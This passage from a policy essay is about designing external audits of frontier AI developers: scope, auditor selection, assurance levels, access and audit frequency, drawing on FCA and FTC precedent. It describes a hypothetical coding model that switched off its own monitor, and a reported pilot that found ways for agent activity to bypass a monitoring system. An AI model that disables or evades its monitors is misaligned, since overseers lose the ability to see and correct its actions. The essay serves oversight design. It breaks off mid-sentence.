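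When the company hires the expert, FCA rules set the most important clauses of their contract. The expert must cooperate with the FCA and deliver the report it asked for by its deadline. The contract must require and permit the expert to tell the FCA about suspected breaches that could matter to it, and the company must waive any confidentiality that would prevent this. The FCA can enforce these clauses against the expert, and nobody can change them without its consent. Otherwise, a company could accept a wide scope from the regulator and then narrow it in its contract with the expert.

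An expert hired by the company normally reports to the FCA through the company, which can comment in writing first. This gives the company a chance to push for softer wording, but the FCA can ask for earlier drafts and working papers to see what changed. An expert appointed by the FCA reports to it directly.

In the financial year 2025/26, the FCA used the power 31 times. The company appointed the expert in 26 cases and the FCA in five, and 11 expert firms carried out all the reviews. Between April and June 2026 the FCA ordered eight more reviews, none under a direct contract with the expert, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*. The PRA also rarely contracts directly. The Bank of England records nine PRA reviews in the third quarter of 2025/26, none under a direct contract, and no reviews in the fourth. In the quarter to May 31, 2026, the PRA ordered four reviews and contracted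 directly for one, according to the Bank of England's *PRA s166 reports commissioned in Q1 2026/27*.

The FCA may appoint the expert itself if it needs a report urgently, if the subject is sensitive, or if one review covers several companies. It keeps a panel of firms for this purpose, so it does not have to start a search during a crisis. An AI regulator that wanted the same power would need to assemble its panel before the first serious incident.

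The 19 FCA reviews that finished in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, or £2.5 million on average. Costs varied widely, and three insurance reviews that finished that year cost about £625,000 in total, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). An AI audit might cost more, but £2.5 million is well under 1 percent of the $1 billion a year in research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest as a threshold for regulation.

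The FCA orders these reviews selectively, usually when it has a concern, so the figures don't show that it could set the scope of a yearly audit for every company it oversees. Frontier AI would be more manageable, because there are probably fewer frontier developers than the FCA's 31 reviews a year. The published figures also cover only the number and cost of reviews, not how often the experts were right.

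The rule that the regulator must nominate or approve the expert now extends beyond financial companies. The FCA's *CTPS 13.4 Appointment and reporting process* (2025) applies it to critical third parties, which are outside suppliers that the financial system depends on.

### Facebook's assessor and Cambridge Analytica

In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, accused Facebook of misleading users about who could see their data. In the order that settled the case, the FTC (2012) required an independent assessment of Facebook's privacy programme after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. Facebook selected the assessor, who needed at least three years' experience in privacy and data protection. The FTC's associate director for enforcement could approve or reject the choice "in his or her sole discretion", but had to explain any refusal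 in writing.

The order therefore gave the FTC a veto over the auditor and fixed the frequency of audits, but it was much weaker on scope. The assessor had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they were adequate, and certify that they worked. The order did not specify how to test the controls or what an assessor should do if they did not work. Facebook had to send the FTC the initial assessment automatically, but later ones only on request.

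*Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) found that Google and Facebook, which were under similar orders, had both chosen a type of audit called attestation. In an attestation, management makes statements about its own controls, and the auditor looks for evidence that they are true. Google's assessor confirmed, for example, that the company had a written privacy policy and trained some of its employees in privacy. Facebook's management also wrote the criteria. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certificate to one for a high-jumper who builds the bar and decides its height. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reported that a company could also change the standard between assessments, as Facebook did, and that assessors often accepted written policies as evidence.

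Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, collected Facebook users' data between 2014 and 2016, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*. EPIC, a privacy group, used freedom of information law to obtain assessments of Facebook's controls. One of them, by the accounting firm PwC, which needed the FTC's approval to act as assessor, covered the two years to February 11, 2017. By then Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million users, yet PwC concluded that Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" (EPIC, 2018). That wording closely follows the certificate that the FTC had written into its order.

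Facebook knew at the time that Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data, but it is unclear from the redacted report whether Facebook told PwC (Associated Press, *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks*, 2018). In 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had broken the order in three ways (FTC, *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*). One was failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme, although PwC had certified that Facebook had one. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations. Commissioner Rohit Chopra pointed out that serious failures had occurred while PwC was checking compliance, and doubted that private, for-profit overseers always have the right incentives (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, 2019).

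A stricter test of PwC's qualifications would probably have changed little. The firm had been approved, but it still applied criteria that Facebook had written, and no clause in the assessment section required Facebook to tell the assessor about misuse it had discovered. PwC's next assessment, for the period to February 2019, did find the safeguards ineffective, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. But by then the scandal was public and the FTC was investigating, so the finding is weak evidence that the assessments themselves had improved.

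The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) kept the approval power but changed the assessor's job. The assessor must look for gaps and weaknesses, identify the evidence for each finding, and explain why it is enough. No finding may rest mainly on management's assertions. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor. If Facebook confirms that an outside party misused the data of 500 or more users in breach of its terms, it must tell the assessor and the FTC within 30 days.

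In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, now called Meta, of violating the newer order. Appel (2023) reported in Compliance Week that the alleged violations came to light after an independent assessor found "gaps and weaknesses" in its privacy programme. This was one case, and the FTC had changed several rules at once, but it suggests that a regulator gains more by controlling what the assessor must examine than by approving the choice of assessor.

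### Who may bind the developer

A regulator negotiating with a developer needs to know that the company's representative can make binding commitments. If an engineer promises access to incident logs, the legal department may later overrule them.

A chief executive can give the auditor full access and agree the terms quickly, but also has strong reasons to want a clean report and an on-time release. The 2019 Facebook order deals with this conflict by separating responsibility from control. Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies, but the FTC emphasises in its fact sheet on the order that Zuckerberg does not control the assessor or the board's privacy committee.

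A senior safety officer knows best which models are running and which controls are weak. But that officer may also have designed the controls, and would then be negotiating the terms of an audit of their own work.

A board committee is further from the work. Only directors who are not executives or employees may sit on Facebook's privacy committee. The committee must approve the assessor's appointment or removal, and it meets the assessor every quarter, with management absent for part of the meeting. But a few outside directors who meet four times a year may not know that a model like Larkfield's coding assistant exists.

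The head of internal audit already does a version of this job. According to Gomez and colleagues, that person proposes the internal audit plan and the board approves it. The head of internal audit knows how to choose what to examine but usually cannot order a research division to cooperate. Gomez and colleagues also say that internal audit is hard to keep independent in fast-moving companies still led by their founders.

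It is probably best to split the work. The head of internal audit would negotiate, using the safety officer's list of models, controls and incidents. The chair of the board committee would sign for the company, and the chief executive would be personally responsible for providing the access the company has promised. The head of internal audit could accept a wider scope without the committee's approval, but only the committee could ask for an exclusion, and it would have to give the regulator its reasons.

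The team under audit should not negotiate the scope, even if everyone on it is honest, because it cannot list a problem it has not noticed. Gray observes that the FTC's privacy cases usually arose from problems that a company had overlooked or not properly disclosed, rather than from deliberate wrongdoing. If Larkfield's engineers thought of the disabled monitor as slow software that got in the way, they might leave its logs out of the audit in good faith. The engineers should still correct factual mistakes in the plan and warn the auditor if a test would disrupt a training run.

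### The dispute over internal deployment

Suppose Larkfield hires Oduya, the auditor that found its monitor failures, for the next yearly audit. Larkfield wants to exclude internal deployment (models that only its staff use). It argues that these models change every week, contain its most valuable secrets and cannot harm customers, who never use them. Oduya wants them included because the monitor failed on one of them. Brundage and colleagues support Oduya's position because a model can cause harm without leaving the company.

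If a statute fixes the audit's terms, the outcome depends on its wording. A law that covers "all models in use" would settle the matter in Oduya's favour without a meeting. One that covers "models available to the public" would settle it in Larkfield's favour, and Oduya would have to wait for the legislature to change the law. If the law used a vague word such as "deployed", both sides would need legal advice on what it covers.

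If Larkfield decides, the audit will exclude the coding model. Oduya can decline the work, or it can do the narrower audit and state the exclusion prominently in its report. Larkfield can hire Mercer instead.

If the regulator can only object to the terms Larkfield proposes, Larkfield might file a scope that covers "every model offered to customers", which sounds complete but leaves out the coding model. An official who has never heard of that model has no reason to object, and Larkfield's terms stand when the deadline passes. The rules could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to list what it has left out and attach any disagreement from the auditor.

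If the regulator must approve the terms, an official has to choose, and can look for a compromise. For example, the audit could cover any model that staff have used for more than two weeks, leave out short experiments, and let Oduya read sensitive logs only on Larkfield's premises. The audit may start late as a result. If the official approves the exclusion instead, Larkfield can cite that approval in its defence after an accident. Gray recommends making clear that obtaining an assessment does not by itself protect a company from enforcement. An AI law should make clear that having approved terms does not do so either.

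If the regulator appoints Oduya, it can include internal deployment in the instructions, and Larkfield can only comment on them. But the regulator can name only the systems it knows about, so the law would also have to require Larkfield to provide a full list of its systems. Staff may be less forthcoming with an auditor that the company did not choose. Section 166 addresses this by requiring the company to assist the expert, a duty that a court can enforce by injunction.

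It works best for the regulator to approve the audit's terms and hold a reserve power to appoint the auditor, provided it has staff who know to ask about internal models. If it has too few such staff, a statute that expressly includes internal deployment in the audit's scope would be safer than a right to object that the regulator doesn't use.

### Deadlock and appeal

Under Section 166, if the company and the regulator can't agree on an expert, the regulator can appoint one itself and require the company to pay. The FCA makes few direct appointments, perhaps because the threat of one is usually enough to secure agreement, or perhaps because it prefers to let companies do the hiring. The strict default schedule in Larkfield's invented licence condition would also address deadlock, without requiring the regulator to find an auditor.

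Under the 2012 Facebook order, if the FTC refused an assessor, the company had to find another, but the assessment was still due within 60 days of the end of the reporting period. This rule is useful for AI audits as long as the regulator also has a deadline for approving or refusing an auditor. Otherwise, a slow decision could put a cooperative developer in breach.

The FCA's chapter on skilled persons describes no appeal against the scope or the choice of expert, although a company could ask a court whether the regulator had acted lawfully. An AI regime could offer a quicker route, such as a review within 30 days by officials who did not make the original decision. If the regulator had to give written reasons, as the FTC had to when it refused an assessor, the reviewers could examine them.

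An appeal should not stop the audit. Oduya could start on the undisputed parts while Larkfield preserves the disputed logs, so that no evidence is lost during the appeal. Appeals also tend to favour narrow audits, because a developer can challenge a scope it finds too wide, but members of the public usually cannot challenge one that is too narrow. Publishing the agreed terms before the audit, with any secrets removed, would at least let outsiders object while the terms could still be changed.

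### Changes during an audit

An auditor may discover halfway through that the agreed scope misses the real problem. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. In large or complex skilled person reviews, the FCA expects regular updates from the expert so that it can refocus the report. The terms of Larkfield's audit could let Oduya widen the scope by telling Larkfield and the regulator why, but require the regulator's written consent for anyone to narrow it. Larkfield would need some protection against an auditor who adds work just to increase the bill, perhaps a right to a quick review of any large extension.

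The developer may also change its systems during the audit. The 2019 Facebook order requires the assessor to judge a revised safeguard for the period it was in effect, and to explain the basis for that judgment separately. Under a similar rule, if Larkfield replaced its monitor in November, Oduya would still have to report on how the old one performed in March.

### Several regulators

A frontier developer may answer to Illinois, California, New York and the European Commission at once, and each could want different terms. Regulators' powers already overlap in finance, where the FCA and the PRA both hold the section 166 power, so either could require a review of a large insurer. Under the 2019 order, the Justice Department has the same right as the FTC's official to approve Facebook's assessor, so presumably either can block a candidate.

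Giving every regulator a veto over a single audit would make deadlock more likely. A simpler arrangement would be for one regulator to agree a core scope with the developer and for the others to add what their own laws require. The same auditor could then collect the shared evidence once. For example, if Illinois agreed the core scope of Larkfield's audit, the European Commission could add questions about systemic risk without renegotiating that scope.

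The developer should not choose the lead regulator, because it would have an incentive to pick the most lenient one. The other regulators should keep their powers to order extra audit work, in case the lead regulator agrees to a weak scope.

Confidentiality is a further obstacle. In a skilled person review, the company waives confidentiality towards the FCA, but the expert may not pass protected information to anyone else without consent or another lawful basis. Oduya could face the same restriction if its contract named only one regulator. Larkfield would then have to sign a waiver for each of the other regulators before the audit began, without knowing what Oduya would find.

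## What should an audit cover?

An audit should cover the whole company. An auditor can test one model thoroughly, report accurately that it behaves well, and still mislead readers about the developer that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error: treating one part as if it represented the whole. Developers also keep unreleased versions of their models, variants for particular customers, and internal tools that may have wider permissions than anything the public can use. These systems may behave worse than the main product, and an auditor who examines only that product would miss them.

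An auditor can't examine everything in equal depth, so the scope has to specify which parts of the company the auditor examines, what question the auditor answers about them, and how much evidence the auditor needs to answer it.

### The model, the system and the organisation

Gomez and colleagues divide an internal auditor's work into three levels, which also suit outside auditors. At the model level, the auditor examines how the model behaves and what it could do if someone got around its training. This includes checking whether the developer's tests for dangerous abilities measure real behaviour, and whether its classifiers (programs that block harmful requests and answers) withstand a determined attack. This work gives the most direct evidence of the danger, but few specialists can do it, and the findings go out of date quickly because people keep discovering new ways to get a model to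 ignore its safety training. Testing behaviour also doesn't show how well the company protects the model from theft.

At the system level, the auditor examines the software and procedures around the model. This includes checking who can access its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whether the logs record the right events, whether monitoring produces alerts that staff can act on, and whether staff can contain an incident. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills for this, and their findings stay valid longer because infrastructure changes more slowly than methods of attack. But the auditor may learn whether the company would notice an attack on the model's safeguards without learning how often such attacks succeed, and so can't tell how much danger the controls have to contain.

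The organisational level, which Gomez and colleagues call governance, concerns who may approve a release, who can stop one, and whether warnings reach the board. It is the cheapest and least disruptive level to audit, since the auditor mostly reads documents and interviews people. It is also the level where good paperwork most easily misleads an auditor. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but attackers exploited known software flaws that it had not repaired.

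A company can get clean results at each level and still be unsafe. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model which refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm when other software lets it use tools and take many steps on its own. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use. They therefore want a lead auditor to put the evidence together. They also want that auditor to look at computing hardware, because records of a company's chip use can reveal a training run or an internal model that nobody mentioned.

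The scope must also specify which harms the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues propose four kinds: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft or tampering, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. They exclude slow social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, since these are hard to trace to one company's actions. They consider emotional dependence and similar harms to be outside the California and New York laws on frontier AI. An audit against a law that covers only catastrophic risk, such as the Illinois law, would largely leave them out too.

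### Compliance, standards and remaining risk

An auditor who has examined all three levels at Larkfield, the invented developer, could still be answering any of three questions: whether Larkfield followed its own safety framework, whether it met a standard that somebody else wrote, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own framework, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework and its implementation are enough to address the risk.

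Compliance is hard to check when a commitment is vague, such as Larkfield's promise to investigate safety incidents "promptly". Homewood and colleagues suggest three ways to handle such wording. The reviewer can apply the framework's text as it stands, turn it into a list of controls and check each one, or turn it into a set of processes and grade how mature each is. As a control, Larkfield's promise might become a rule that an engineer opens every alert within one working day and records its cause within ten. The auditor can then count how often engineers met both deadlines. Larkfield and the auditor should agree on the deadlines before the auditor sees any logs, so that they don't set them to fit the time Larkfield actually took. Brundage and colleagues recommend this sort of advance commitment for audit tests generally.

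When an audit uses an outside standard, the developer no longer defines its own success. Information security has such standards, including the international standard ISO 27001, under which Anthropic is certified. For frontier AI safety as a whole, Brundage and colleagues find no criteria that are both widely accepted and detailed enough to use. An auditor who had to decide whether Larkfield followed "industry best practice" would therefore have to decide largely for itself what that practice is.

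It is harder still to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that is partly a question of values. An auditor can judge whether Larkfield's evidence supports its estimate of the risk, but legislators and regulators should decide how much risk the public should bear. Skill in testing models gives an auditor no special authority over that decision. Developers' own definitions of acceptable risk don't resolve the question either. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define it partly by what competitors have already released. If every company did so, risk could rise across the industry while each of them complied with its framework.

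For now, the auditor should probably answer the compliance question fully, apply outside standards where they exist, and report how large the remaining risk appears without declaring it acceptable. The auditor should also state which question each conclusion in the report answers.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels from AAL-1 to AAL-4. The grade applies to the audit rather than the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

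**AAL-1** gives limited assurance. The auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. It can query several versions of the model, read the reasoning the model writes before answering, and switch safety classifiers on and off. It also interviews a few key staff and receives an organisation chart and written statements from the company. It takes the statements largely on trust. It may conclude, for example, that in three weeks of testing it found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It can say little about the company's other models, and it would not detect deliberate concealment.

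An **AAL-2** audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months or longer and covers company practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor sees some of the model's internal workings, complete safety cases, and records of computing use and past incidents, and interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. It repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one in use. It assumes that the areas it sampled resemble the rest and that nobody is deceiving it. The auditor may claim that it reproduced the company's results and that staff followed the release procedure for a particular model.

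**AAL-3, high assurance.** The lead auditor stays for several years. It has full access to every model and can examine any system, process or decision. It reviews major training runs and releases as they happen. It must trust that its monitoring tools work and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. It can claim that the company carried out no hidden training run above an agreed size.

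**AAL-4, very high assurance.** The auditors assume that a well-funded company may be trying to cheat. Several teams work independently, inspect sites without warning, keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. They rely on trust only to rule out a few remote possibilities, such as an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. They can claim that the company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them. Brundage and colleagues borrow this level from the verification of arms control treaties, and think it might one day serve an agreement between the United States and China.

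One very uncertain estimate puts the cost of an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit at about $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

Brundage and colleagues recommend at least an AAL-1 audit for all frontier AI, and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. That group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best then available. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, so developers can already buy it, and it gives outsiders better evidence than self-assessment does. AAL-2 relies less on what the company says and covers more of the company. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and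 AAL-4 infeasible, and they warn that demanding the impossible encourages auditors to cut corners. They don't make a more specific recommendation because the right level depends on the consequences of a mistaken audit.

The AAL-1 baseline is realistic but low. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other professions' standards. An AAL-1 audit of Larkfield's public chatbot would not cover the internal coding model that switched off its monitor. AAL-2 is the lowest level that would give an auditor a good chance of finding that failure, because its evidence includes past incidents. Any law or contract that requires "an audit" should name a level, because otherwise the developer may buy the cheapest one.

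### What the auditor needs to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model, AL1 to AL3. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access is complete and includes the ability to retrain the model. These access levels are easy to confuse with the assurance levels, but they grade what an evaluator can see, not how far anyone should trust the conclusion.

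Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate parts of access. Evaluators who don't know how the developer ran its own tests may misread their results, and those with little time can't redesign a test that fails. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An evaluator with four days of full access may well learn less than one with two months of black-box access.

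Four inclusions cause most of the argument, because each requires the developer to show outsiders something it would rather keep to itself.

| Contested part | What the auditor needs | What could leak | One way to protect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | A list of models in internal use, their permissions, monitoring and incident logs, and computing records to check that the list is complete | Source code and research plans | The auditor reads logs on the company's premises, on a device the company monitors |
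| Unreleased models | Queries to recent versions, including one that does not refuse requests, and the developer's test results | Abilities, release dates and details of the design | The auditor works through an interface that withholds the weights and limits time and queries |
| Information security | Lists of who can reach the weights, system settings, records of past breaches | A guide for thieves | A small specialist team works in a room with no outside connection |
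| Safety decision-making | Minutes, release checklists, records of warnings, staff interviews | Internal disagreements and weaknesses in controls | Few people see the papers, under a confidentiality agreement |

Larkfield objected earlier that its internal models change too often to audit. Gomez and colleagues agree that model-level audits may be infeasible for versions that developers revise rapidly. But the permissions, the monitor and the incident log stay in place from one version to the next, so an auditor can examine those without testing every version. The objection therefore justifies auditing internal models differently rather than leaving them out.

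The case for auditing unreleased models is that an audit after release comes too late to prevent harm the release has already caused. Auditors also learn less from the public version, because its safeguards hide what the model could do without them. However, Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to help with a cyberattack, and that long evaluations can interfere with release schedules. Restricting who can use that version would address most of the danger, but evaluations could still delay releases.

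Information security is the hardest area to audit, because giving an auditor access creates another route for attackers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one example, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a faulty setting during a compliance review and later used it to reach data belonging to Capital One, a bank. Banks and cloud companies still routinely hire private security reviewers, because the reviewers also find weaknesses before attackers do. Leaving security out of AI audits would be a serious gap. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen, and a company can guard its public product well while leaving the stored model weights exposed. If a separate firm does the security work, Brundage and colleagues want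 the lead auditor to see its findings.

Auditing how a developer makes safety decisions requires the least technical access and may embarrass the developer the most. It also helps the auditor decide how far to trust the rest of the evidence, for instance by showing whether the people who wrote a safety case were under pressure to finish it. Interviews are valuable but unreliable. According to Homewood and colleagues, employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management, and sometimes censor themselves. Employees are probably more likely to censor themselves when a company lawyer is present.

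### Protecting secrets on both sides

Some members of an audit team need less access than others. Gomez and colleagues suggest that generalists read policies on ordinary company systems, while technical specialists examine the most sensitive material in a clean room. The specialists would be unable to copy text, capture the screen or attach a drive, and the company would log what they do. Apollo Research worked under lighter limits when it tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for scheming. OpenAI let it read the models' private reasoning, but only for a fixed period and at a restricted rate.

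The auditor also needs to keep its tests secret. A developer that sees the questions can train its model to pass them, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer can't observe. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip, can protect both sides by running the auditor's test on the developer's model without showing either to the other party. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still need all parties online at the same time. The method is promising, but an auditor starting work now would have to rely mainly on locked rooms and contracts.

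An auditor can sometimes work without access to confidential material if it limits its conclusions. METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether outsiders could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to reach dangerous abilities. It worked from documents about the method and had no access to the weights, so it could make recommendations on the method but could not confirm the results.

### The Frontier Model Forum's narrower view

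The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has described a smaller role for outsiders. In its 2025 report, it supports third-party assessment "where appropriate", mainly to check claims about a model's most dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. The Forum says that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, and that their work complements the company's internal safety processes and corporate governance but does not replace them.

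The Frontier Model Forum expressly left AI auditing and regulatory compliance out of the report, so it would be unfair to read the report as opposing wider audits. The Forum planned a follow-up relating the report's terms to established standards for outside testing, but its *Publications* page still listed no such document in September 2026.

The narrower approach has advantages. Few organisations can assess frontier models well, and their time is best spent where a mistake would matter. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous threshold, repeating those tests takes less work than repeating all of them and is probably almost as informative. Giving assessors less information also limits the damage from a leak. However, the Forum acknowledges that a reviewer who reads a safety case sees how the developer meant the safeguards to work, which may differ from how they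 work under stress.

The Forum suggests that a few targeted checks may be enough for models that are far from a threshold. But the developer judges that distance using its own tests, so if they miss a dangerous ability, the model also gets a lighter outside check. An assessor could reduce this problem by choosing a few supposedly safe models at random for deeper testing.

Brundage and colleagues also want access to be proportional to the audit, so the two positions are closer than the terms "deep access" and "minimum information" suggest. They differ mostly over what question the audit should answer. An assessor needs fairly little information to check the results of Larkfield's staged attacks on its monitor, but the minimum for judging whether Larkfield's safeguards work in practice includes the incident log.

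### A scope statement for Larkfield

The statement below is invented. Larkfield has hired Oduya, the auditor that found its monitor failures, for a yearly audit at AAL-2, and the regulator has approved these terms.

| Term | Agreed scope |
|---|---|
| Period | January 1 to December 31 of last year. Oduya may read older records that explain an event in this period. |
| Questions | Did Larkfield follow its published safety policy? Did its information security meet ISO 27001? Oduya will describe the remaining risk but will not say whether it is acceptable. |
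| Models | Every model that Larkfield released, and every model that its staff used for more than two weeks, including the coding model. Successive versions count as one model. |
| Controls | Tests for dangerous abilities, classifiers, monitoring, protection of weights, incident response and release approval. |
| Standard | The safety policy in force during the period, restated as 40 controls that both parties signed before Oduya saw any records; and ISO 27001. |
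| Access | Grey-box access to the models; complete safety cases, logs and minutes; private interviews. Oduya reads source code only on Larkfield's premises. |
| Sampling | From the 1,200 entries in the incident log, every entry in which a monitor stopped or a model exceeded its permissions, and 60 of the rest at random. Oduya also repeats 10 of Larkfield's 80 capability tests. Oduya makes all the selections. |
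| Exclusions | Models that staff used for two weeks or less, because there are too many to examine. Tampering with chips before delivery, because AAL-2 methods cannot detect it. Users' emotional dependence on AI, because the policy does not cover it. |
| Changes | Oduya may widen the scope by giving Larkfield and the regulator written reasons. Larkfield may request a quick review of a large extension, but must preserve the records meanwhile. Nobody may narrow the scope without the regulator's written consent. |

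Without the line about successive versions, Larkfield could keep the coding model out of the audit indefinitely by replacing it every 13 days.

The sampling rule matters even more. Four of the 1,200 entries record the coding model switching off its monitor. If Oduya picked 60 entries at random, it would have only about a 19 percent chance of drawing any of them. Oduya therefore has to look for the serious entries deliberately. It should also search the raw log, because Larkfield's engineers may have recorded a disabled monitor as slow software.

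The random sample tests how staff handle everything else. Even if Oduya finds that staff dealt properly with all 60, it could not rule out, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, that they had mishandled more than 50 of the others. Oduya should therefore report the sample size and avoid saying that Larkfield investigates every incident.

### How one exclusion changes the conclusion

Under these terms, Oduya reads the four entries from March and can report that Larkfield broke its own policy by not investigating when its coding model repeatedly disabled a monitor.

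Now suppose that Larkfield had persuaded the regulator to add an exclusion for the coding model's logs, on the grounds that they contain unreleased source code, and that Oduya finds staff handled the other incidents properly. Oduya may then report that Larkfield followed its incident policy for the models whose logs Oduya examined, but not that Larkfield followed the policy as a whole, because the policy applies to every model and Oduya has no evidence about one of them. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors list each exclusion in the report with the reason for it, so the compliance statement should appear next to a statement about the excluded logs. If Larkfield quoted only the compliance statement in a press release, it would mislead the public even though the statement is true.

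The reason for the exclusion is also weak, because Oduya could have read the logs on Larkfield's premises. If the regulator had refused the exclusion and Larkfield had withheld the logs anyway, Oduya could have declined to give any favourable opinion on Larkfield's incident response. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Oduya still could not have reported that the monitor had failed, because it would not have seen the logs.

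## How often should audits take place?

Audit frequency should depend on what is being audited. An annual audit of how a company makes safety decisions is probably enough, but an auditor should check its security settings about every quarter and examine each important new model separately. Some events, such as a serious incident, should prompt an audit ahead of schedule.

### Calendar audits, event-triggered audits and continuous examination

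A calendar audit is due on a fixed date, so both sides can plan for it and the developer can't postpone it if a bad result looks likely. But Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that a predictable schedule also gives a company time to curate documents and influence how staff behave. They suggest adding unannounced visits, which are standard in nuclear safeguards and food inspection, though an AI developer may need notice to vet the visitors and arrange access.

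An event-triggered audit takes place when the risk has changed, and its scope can be narrow. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. But most of these events are visible only inside the company, so the auditor depends on the developer to report them.

Continuous examination can be done by software or by people. Gomez and colleagues mean software that collects and tests records automatically. This interrupts staff less, but the software is expensive to build and must itself be checked. Charnock and colleagues mean embedded evaluators, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants or the federal examiners permanently based at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

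In a March 2026 pilot, one METR employee working on site spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the employee found that changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitor, and that a bug left some helper agents unmonitored. Software that reviewed only the monitor's alerts would have missed both faults, because unmonitored activity produces no alerts.

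| Type of audit | When an auditor learns of Larkfield's March failures | Main cost | Demand on the developer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, every January | Ten months later | A full audit each time | Heavy but predictable |
| Event-triggered | Within weeks, if Larkfield reports them | Auditors kept available at short notice | Heavy, and often during an incident |
| Continuous, by software | The same day, if the software checks that the monitor is running | Building and maintaining the software | Light once it works |
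| Continuous, by people | Within days, if they can see the logs | Permanent staff, desks and supervision | Steady |

Gomez and colleagues treat a yearly audit as the professional baseline for high-risk areas, and note that more frequent formal audits are rarely documented even in dangerous industries. Charnock and colleagues think continuous assessment is already warranted, with public reports at least quarterly. Where that isn't feasible, they would accept periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events. The recommendations differ partly because Gomez and colleagues consider a company's whole system of control, while Charnock and colleagues concentrate on its internal use of AI, which changes much faster.

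### Matching the interval to what changes

Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. They would examine governance, safety culture and general security once or twice a year, use events such as training runs and releases to trigger reviews, and monitor software settings and model behaviour automatically. The intervals below follow the same principle but are shorter for security, because one wrong setting can expose a model's weights and nobody can recover a stolen copy.

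| Part of the company | Suggested interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Yearly | The people who may approve or stop a release rarely change |
| Information security | Quarterly, with automatic alerts in between | Staff, permissions and settings change often |
| Models | Before each important release, and before wide internal use | Results for one model may not hold for the next |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Continuously | Developers keep changing the agents' tools and permissions |

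Even governance can change within a year. Gomez and colleagues point out that a reorganisation or rapid hiring can disrupt established procedures long before the next audit.

The audit plan also needs updating more often than the audits take place. Professional standards for internal audit require a fresh risk assessment at least yearly, and their guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which reported in August 2025 that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. An auditor working from a plan written in August could have given too little time to that risk. Revising the plan takes little time, mostly that of the head of internal audit.

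Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to lapse when the facts behind it change. A favourable finding on Larkfield's chatbot, for instance, would name the model version and the safeguards, and would need review if Larkfield replaced either. They concede that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material.

### The arithmetic of unexamined changes

Suppose a developer makes *r* material changes a year at a steady rate, and an auditor examines the company every *T* years. The number of unexamined changes rises steadily from zero just after an audit to *rT* just before the next, so the average is *rT*/2. The auditor carries out 1/*T* audits a year.

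For a developer that makes six material changes a year, the results are:

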